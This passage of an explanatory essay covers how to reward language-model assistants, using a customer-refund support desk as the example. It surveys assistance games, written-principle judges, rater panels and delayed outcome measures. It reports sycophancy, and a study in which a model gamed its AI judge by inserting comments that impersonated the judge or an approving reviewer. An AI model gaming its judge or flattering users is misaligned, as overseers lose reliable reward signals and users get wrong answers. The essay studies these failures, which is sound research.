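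The developer also has to know the goal to calculate rewards during training. In Minecraft the goal was a stored plan, but a support desk has no equivalent. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that one model could play a person with a written task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The judge would still be a proxy, but it would at least be given the task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to language-model agents that decide when to ask a question. In its tests, the agent's model of the user deliberately differs from the simulated user, as it would from a real person.

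The model of the person is the weakest part of this approach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the AI infers from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. Suppose a customer asks whether the money will come off the next bill. The assistant believes that 80% of customers who want a credit would ask this, but only 2% of those who want a refund. It therefore calculates a 96% chance that the customer wants a credit and arranges one without asking. If both kinds of customer in fact ask this equally often, the chance is still only 40%, and arranging the credit has an expected value of −2, compared with 9 for checking with the customer first.

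Laidlaw and colleagues found the same problem in Minecraft. They tried eight models of the player. The assistants that performed worst had trained with simulated players who simply maximised their reward. Those players built much faster than real people, whose actions they predicted poorly. The best results came from combining imitation of real players with planning.

An assistance game also assumes one shared reward, but the customer wants a refund and the company may profit if some customers give up. If θ stands for the company's goal, the assistant could use what it learns about each customer to work out who will give up. If θ stands for the customer's goal, the company has to accept lower profits. A developer could weight the two goals, but the theory doesn't determine the weights.

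### Judging by written principles

Developers can also replace raters' tastes with written rules. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model applies a list of principles to revise answers and to choose between them. Developers then train a reward model on those choices, and the rest of the process is like RLHF.

Rules are attractive when raters' preferences are the problem. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to the preference data and take this as evidence for explicit rules or oversight by models. They add that a developer who can reliably detect agreement could subtract a penalty for it from the reward, and they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which such penalties reduced sycophancy. But users are often right, so penalising all agreement would also punish correct answers. The rule has to distinguish agreement with false claims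 from agreement with true ones, and the judge therefore needs to know which claims are true.

An AI judge can also accept too many wrong answers. In 14 of the 20 test conditions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer. Human raters had shown the same weakness in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

A model can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses even when the judging rule is simple. Kenton and colleagues' judge only had to decide whether a final answer was correct. Without a critic, the model learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an approving reviewer. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included such comments. Hacking developed faster when the judge compared two solutions, as is usual in RLHF, than when it assessed one at a time.

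Written principles make a company's standards easier to inspect and change. The support company could add a rule against promising refunds that its policy doesn't grant, and an AI judge given the policy could apply that rule to every draft. But someone has to write the rule, and a company that profits from customers' confusion might leave it out.

### Putting the question to a panel

A panel can reduce the effect of individual raters' mistakes. In the DeepMind trials, a majority vote raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five raters were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that raters often made the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct.

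Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven judges who read debates. Weighted voting, which counts some votes more than others, worked best and raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of the panel methods significantly helped AI judges. During discussion among similar judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than they adopted them. The pattern reversed in more varied panels.

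These judges had no stake in the answers, so the results are about accuracy, not whose interests a reward should serve. A panel of affected people could help decide that. Customers who have waited for a refund would probably notice confusing instructions that a paid rater accepts, and support workers could object to an assistant that stops them from learning the job.

Being affected can also bias people's judgement, as seems to have happened when Chatbot Arena's voters rated replies to their own messages. Panel members should probably see the policy and the outcome first, then judge cases similar to their own but not their own cases. A company would still have to decide who counts as affected, and a majority could outvote the few customers who suffer most.

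### Waiting for the result

The support company could ask customers a month later whether they got their money. This would catch draft A without a simulator, a critic or a theory of the customer. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

How long to wait before collecting feedback depends on how long the effects last. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as outcomes are measured for longer. If each day matters 90% as much as the day before, measuring outcomes for a week can miss up to 43% of the largest possible difference between two policies, compared with about 4% for a month.

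Training algorithms are usually designed for immediate rewards. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026) describes a method that stores late rewards and uses them to correct later training steps. In a small artificial problem, it reduced the bias caused by late rewards by a factor of up to 47.9. Raj designed it for slow tests and human review queues, which delay a reward by a few training steps. A month's delay is harder to handle because the company may have replaced the model that wrote the reply by then.

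Delayed measures are therefore easier to use for choosing between finished versions than for scoring each draft. Suppose 90% of customers who are owed a refund get it with one version of the assistant and 92% with another. The company would need to follow up with about 3,200 such customers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A large company could do that, but it would take much longer than counting thumbs-up clicks. Customers who gave up might also be the least likely to answer the survey.

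Welfare is harder to measure than a refund. Asking people how satisfied they are after a year would miss the harm to Bob, who would approve of the conspiracy theories once they had converted him. A company could also record outcomes that don't depend on approval, such as how well a support worker does without the assistant or whether someone repaired a damaged friendship. Those measures can show a loss that the person doesn't notice or mind. But someone still has to decide which losses matter, and the worker who never wanted to learn the refund policy may disagree with that decision.
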